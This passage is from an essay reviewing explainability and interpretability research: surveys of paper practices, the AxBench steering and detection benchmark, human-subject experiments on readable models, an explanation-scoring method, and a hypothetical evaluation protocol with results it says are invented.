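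One study surveyed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 by having a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. By the model's answers, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method, 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, 11 per cent formally defined what they were trying to achieve, and 11 per cent included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them. An error rate of about 12 per cent hardly matters for the 77 per cent figure, but it could badly distort the two figures of 11 per cent.

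The best argument against this programme is that deep learning developed without foundations. Engineers found designs that worked, and theory still lags behind practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that those engineers could watch accuracy rise on shared benchmarks, whereas explanation researchers have no clear way to tell whether they are making progress. This is a good diagnosis, but it supports building shared tests at least as much as agreeing on definitions first. Moshkovitz and colleagues don't ask anyone to stop developing methods, and they mainly criticise methods that claim to help people, not research that studies networks for scientific reasons.

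### Judging research by the decisions it enables

Orgad and colleagues would judge interpretability research by what people do with it. They call a finding actionable if it leads someone to make a decision outside interpretability research that they wouldn't have made otherwise. A paper rates highly if it specifies the action precisely and shows that the action works. In one of their examples, researchers training a robot on recorded demonstrations estimated which ones were making it worse, removed them, and got state-of-the-art results with 33 per cent of the original data.

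The best reason for this standard is that it forces researchers to compare their tools with ordinary methods. Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers grade interpretability tools "on a curve", against one another, when a developer would want to know whether a tool works better than a well-written prompt. Few papers seem ready for that test. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

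David Bau, an interpretability researcher, objects that nobody can predict which discoveries will be useful. One of Orgad and colleagues' own examples supports his objection. The discovery of "induction heads", attention heads that help transformers learn from examples in a prompt, later influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. A reviewer would probably have given the original discovery a low score for actionability. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work has value and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible.

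An explanation can lead to a useful action without being right, as Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation-highlighting system shows. Anyone who cares about faithfulness has to test for it separately.

### Using a language model to build a readable one

For narrow tasks, a general-purpose system can handle part of the task and leave the decision to a component that people can read. Orgad and colleagues mention a 2025 system by Prenosil and others that combines GPT-4 with rule-based expert systems to extract data from clinical records. They say its transparency let radiologists use it confidently while keeping oversight, but they give no accuracy figures.

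Readable rules don't help much if the language model supplies the wrong facts. Suppose the model extracts ten facts from each report and gets each one right 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten facts will be right in only about 82 per cent of reports. A doctor could understand every rule and still have to check the facts against the original text.

The language model can also be used only during development. In *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting concepts in text and steering language models towards them, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this. For each of 500 concepts, they collected 144 training examples, half of which GPT-4o mini had written to include the concept. Each generated example cost less than $0.00006, which comes to under a cent per concept. They then trained a logistic regression that counts words and gives each word a weight,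 much like a scorecard.

This word-counting model detected the concepts in new passages with an average AUC of 0.914, compared with 0.929 for a large language model asked to rate each passage directly. That is a small loss for a model whose every weight a person can read. However, language models wrote the test passages too, and Wu and colleagues warn that word counts benefit from statistical quirks in such text. They included the word counter only as a baseline, and it might do much worse on text that people wrote.

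This approach is appealing because no opaque model takes part in the final decision. Its main weakness is that the small model inherits the large one's mistakes, as image classifiers did when another AI model mislabelled their concepts. The approach also needs a fixed task, so it can replace a chatbot that sorts complaints but not one that answers whatever people ask.

### Do explanations help people?

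Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 had titles or abstracts that suggested a test with people, and when the team read those, they found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the total, had run one.

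The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search looked for "human" or "user" just before words such as "test", "trial", "feedback" or "interview", but not before "study". It would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues say that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7 per cent. They also cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which only one in five tested explanations on users.

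Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts. Many simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative. Some papers without a test argued that they didn't need one because their models were explainable by design.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) gives a good reason to doubt that argument. It reports four randomised experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but the formula used either two inputs or eight, and only some participants could see its weights.

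People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than other people followed those of the eight-input model with hidden weights, even though participants in the first experiment would on average have done better by copying the model's predictions.

The result was more surprising for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. Participants who could see the weights corrected this overestimate less than those who couldn't. The same happened in a second experiment with prices closer to the American median.

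The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. In a third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who could see the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

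The participants in these experiments were members of the public working quickly online, and each judged one prediction at a time. Caruana and colleagues found the strange heart-rate curve by studying a whole model before anyone used it, which is a different task. The experiments are strong evidence against assuming that a judge or loan officer will catch a model's errors because its formula is on the screen, but much weaker evidence against giving the formula to an auditor. They also suggest that people who use a readable model should make their own estimate first and get a warning when a case is unusual.

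### AxBench: steering against a simple prompt

AxBench makes the comparison with ordinary methods that Orgad and colleagues want. Wu and colleagues gave two of Google's Gemma 2 models everyday instructions and tried to make each answer include a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give

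$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{1}} = 1.5$$

while a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. A method can't win by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignoring the question.

Besides prompting, the researchers tried fine-tuning, which is further training on examples. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, and LoReFT trains small edits to the model's internal activity. They also tried methods that use a single direction in that activity. "Difference in means" finds the direction by subtracting the average activity on text without a concept from the average on text with it. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, learns a direction that can be used both to detect a concept and to steer the model.

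| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting steered the models best, and its lead grew with model size. Its average score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the sparse autoencoder's stayed near 0.16.

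The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering. Detection and steering also diverged for sparse autoencoders. Using labelled examples to choose better features raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score. Showing that a model's concepts are easy to detect, as Guide Labs did for Steerling, therefore doesn't show that people can control the model through them.

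The sparse autoencoders may have been at a disadvantage because a language model had labeled their features automatically. If a feature labeled "bridges" actually responds to the word "bridge" rather than the concept, steering with it will score poorly even if the feature itself works well. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels partly explain the low score.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by labelling features with tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". With these labels, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA's score on AxBench but still trailed prompting. This is a big improvement, but the researchers kept only the 50 best matches that passed their filters, one of which estimated how well a feature would steer. The result therefore shows that some features steer well, but doesn't show that a developer can find a good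 one for any concept she chooses.

Jørgensen and Hansen also say the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. But that training is part of the product, and developers will use whatever works. An internal method needs some other advantage, such as being harder for users to override than a prompt, and a benchmark would have to test that advantage directly.

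### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

An explanation of how a model uses its inputs should let someone predict the model's output. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turn this idea into a score for models of tabular data. They convert an explanation into one curve per input, read each curve's value for a new case, and add the values up. They fit only a constant, which sets the overall level, to the model's predictions, so a powerful second model can't make a poor explanation look good.

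The SHAP curve for an input comes from sorting the cases into about 20 groups by that input's value and averaging its contributions within each group. Suppose a credit model predicts an average default risk of 30 per cent. For one applicant, the curves add 12 percentage points for her high card balances and 5 for her young accounts, so the explanation predicts 47 per cent. If the model predicts 55 per cent because it adds extra risk for the combination, the explanation is 8 points too low.

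The score is the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the rebuilt predictor reproduces on new data. Across 13 real datasets and four kinds of opaque model, SHAP scored 0.798 and LIME 0.540. Partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one input changes, scored 0.702. When the researchers shuffled the values along each curve, every method scored below zero, which is worse than always predicting the average, so the score depends on what the explanation contains.

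They also measured how well each predictor forecast the real outcomes:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Opaque models, average of four kinds | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Predictor rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Predictor rebuilt from partial dependence plots | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Predictor rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results count somewhat against Rudin's view, because a company that uses an opaque model keeps its score of 0.917 and the explanation conveys nearly as much as the additive model would. They don't consider the matter settled, because people may also need to audit or contest a decision.

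The same numbers can support Rudin's side. The company makes its decisions with the 0.917 model, but its explanations describe something closer to the rebuilt predictor, which scores 0.895. SHAP's score of 0.798 means that about a fifth of the variation in the model's predictions goes unexplained. The additive model is slightly more accurate than the rebuilt predictor, and its curves fully account for its predictions. A lender who has to give accurate reasons might reasonably give up 0.017 of AUC for that, but one who only wants to know roughly what a model relies on probably wouldn't.

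Selbæk and Hammer then damaged explanations by known amounts and counted how often each of six measures scored the intact version higher. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. An established measure called faithfulness correlation was right 98.0 per cent of the time and their own measure 96.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Two measures that give higher scores to explanations concentrated on a few inputs were right only about a third of the time, so they usually scored the damaged version higher. A developer who reports such a score as evidence of quality may be mistaking noise for quality.

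The method works only for explanations that add up the separate effects of named inputs, so it does not apply directly to chatbots. But deliberately damaging an explanation to see whether its score falls is useful for any kind of model.

### A protocol for a claimed readable language model

Suppose a company announces a language model with built-in concepts and says people can see how it works. Five tests would show how much of the claim is true. The results below are invented.

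To measure how much performance a readable model gives up, the company can train an opaque model on the same data with the same computing budget, but without the concepts. The readable model's budget has to include labelling its training data. If the opaque model averages 62 on a set of benchmarks and the readable one 60, readability lowers the score by two points, provided that repeated training runs don't vary by that much anyway. If the opaque model can reach 60 with 70 per cent of the budget, readability takes up the other 30 per cent. A gap that widens as the models get larger, across two or three sizes, would be a bad sign for a frontier version.

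The researchers first write down what the explanation implies will happen if they suppress the concept "court proceedings". They then suppress it and measure the model's accuracy on three kinds of question.

| Questions about | Predicted change | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| Court cases | −40 points | −36 points |
| Business contracts | −5 points | −7 points |
| Cooking | 0 points | −18 points |

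The first two rows support the explanation. The third suggests either concept leakage or general damage to the model. Suppressing an unrelated concept of similar strength would help distinguish the two. If cooking scores fall by 18 points again, the damage is probably general.

This is a test of agreement, one of Madsen and colleagues' five conditions. The researchers should run it on whole answers, because the effect on a single token's score may follow automatically from the model's arithmetic. If the company also claims that concepts are a good way to control the model, it has to compare this method with prompting.

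**3. The unexplained share.** The researchers remove the parts of the model that have no names and measure what it can still do. Suppose it scores 60 when complete, 57 without the residual, and 41 with only the named concepts, on a test where guessing scores 25. The named and unnamed concepts together keep 32 of the 35 points above guessing, or 91 per cent, while the named ones alone keep 16, or 46 per cent. A company that published only the 91 per cent figure would hide that more than half of the model's score above guessing depends on parts nobody has named. Removing parts can put the model in a state that never occurred in training, so the researchers should repeat the test with each removed part fixed at its average value.

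**4. A nonsense control.** In the LessWrong replication, pruning found a circuit even for a nonsense task, so the researchers should also test their explanation method on something that has no true explanation. For built-in concepts, they can compare two small copies of the model, one trained on the real labels and one on shuffled labels. If the concepts account for 90 per cent of the real copy's predictions and 88 per cent of the shuffled copy's, the 90 per cent figure is almost no evidence that the names are right. If they account for only 20 per cent of the shuffled copy's predictions, the company has much better evidence that its labels matter.

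**5. A task for users.** The researchers recruit the people the explanations are meant for, such as lawyers who check contract summaries. Each lawyer sees the model's answers, a fifth of which are wrong, and decides which to accept. The researchers randomly assign each lawyer to see the answers alone, with their real explanations, or with explanations taken from different answers on the same subject.

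| What the lawyers see | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Answer and real explanation | 60% | 90% | 84% |
| Answer and mismatched explanation | 42% | 85% | 76% |

The first row is the comparison that most explanation research lacks. Without it, the company could report 84 per cent as a success when accepting every answer would have scored 80. Here the real explanations help, and the results with mismatched explanations show that the content of the real ones is responsible, not just the extra reading. If both kinds had raised the share of wrong answers caught to 60 per cent, the reason would probably have been that the lawyers checked more carefully when they had more to read. If the real explanations had lowered that share, as visible weights did for the apartment with three bathrooms, the company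 would have had a reason to hide them from lawyers making quick decisions, even if the model had passed the other four tests.
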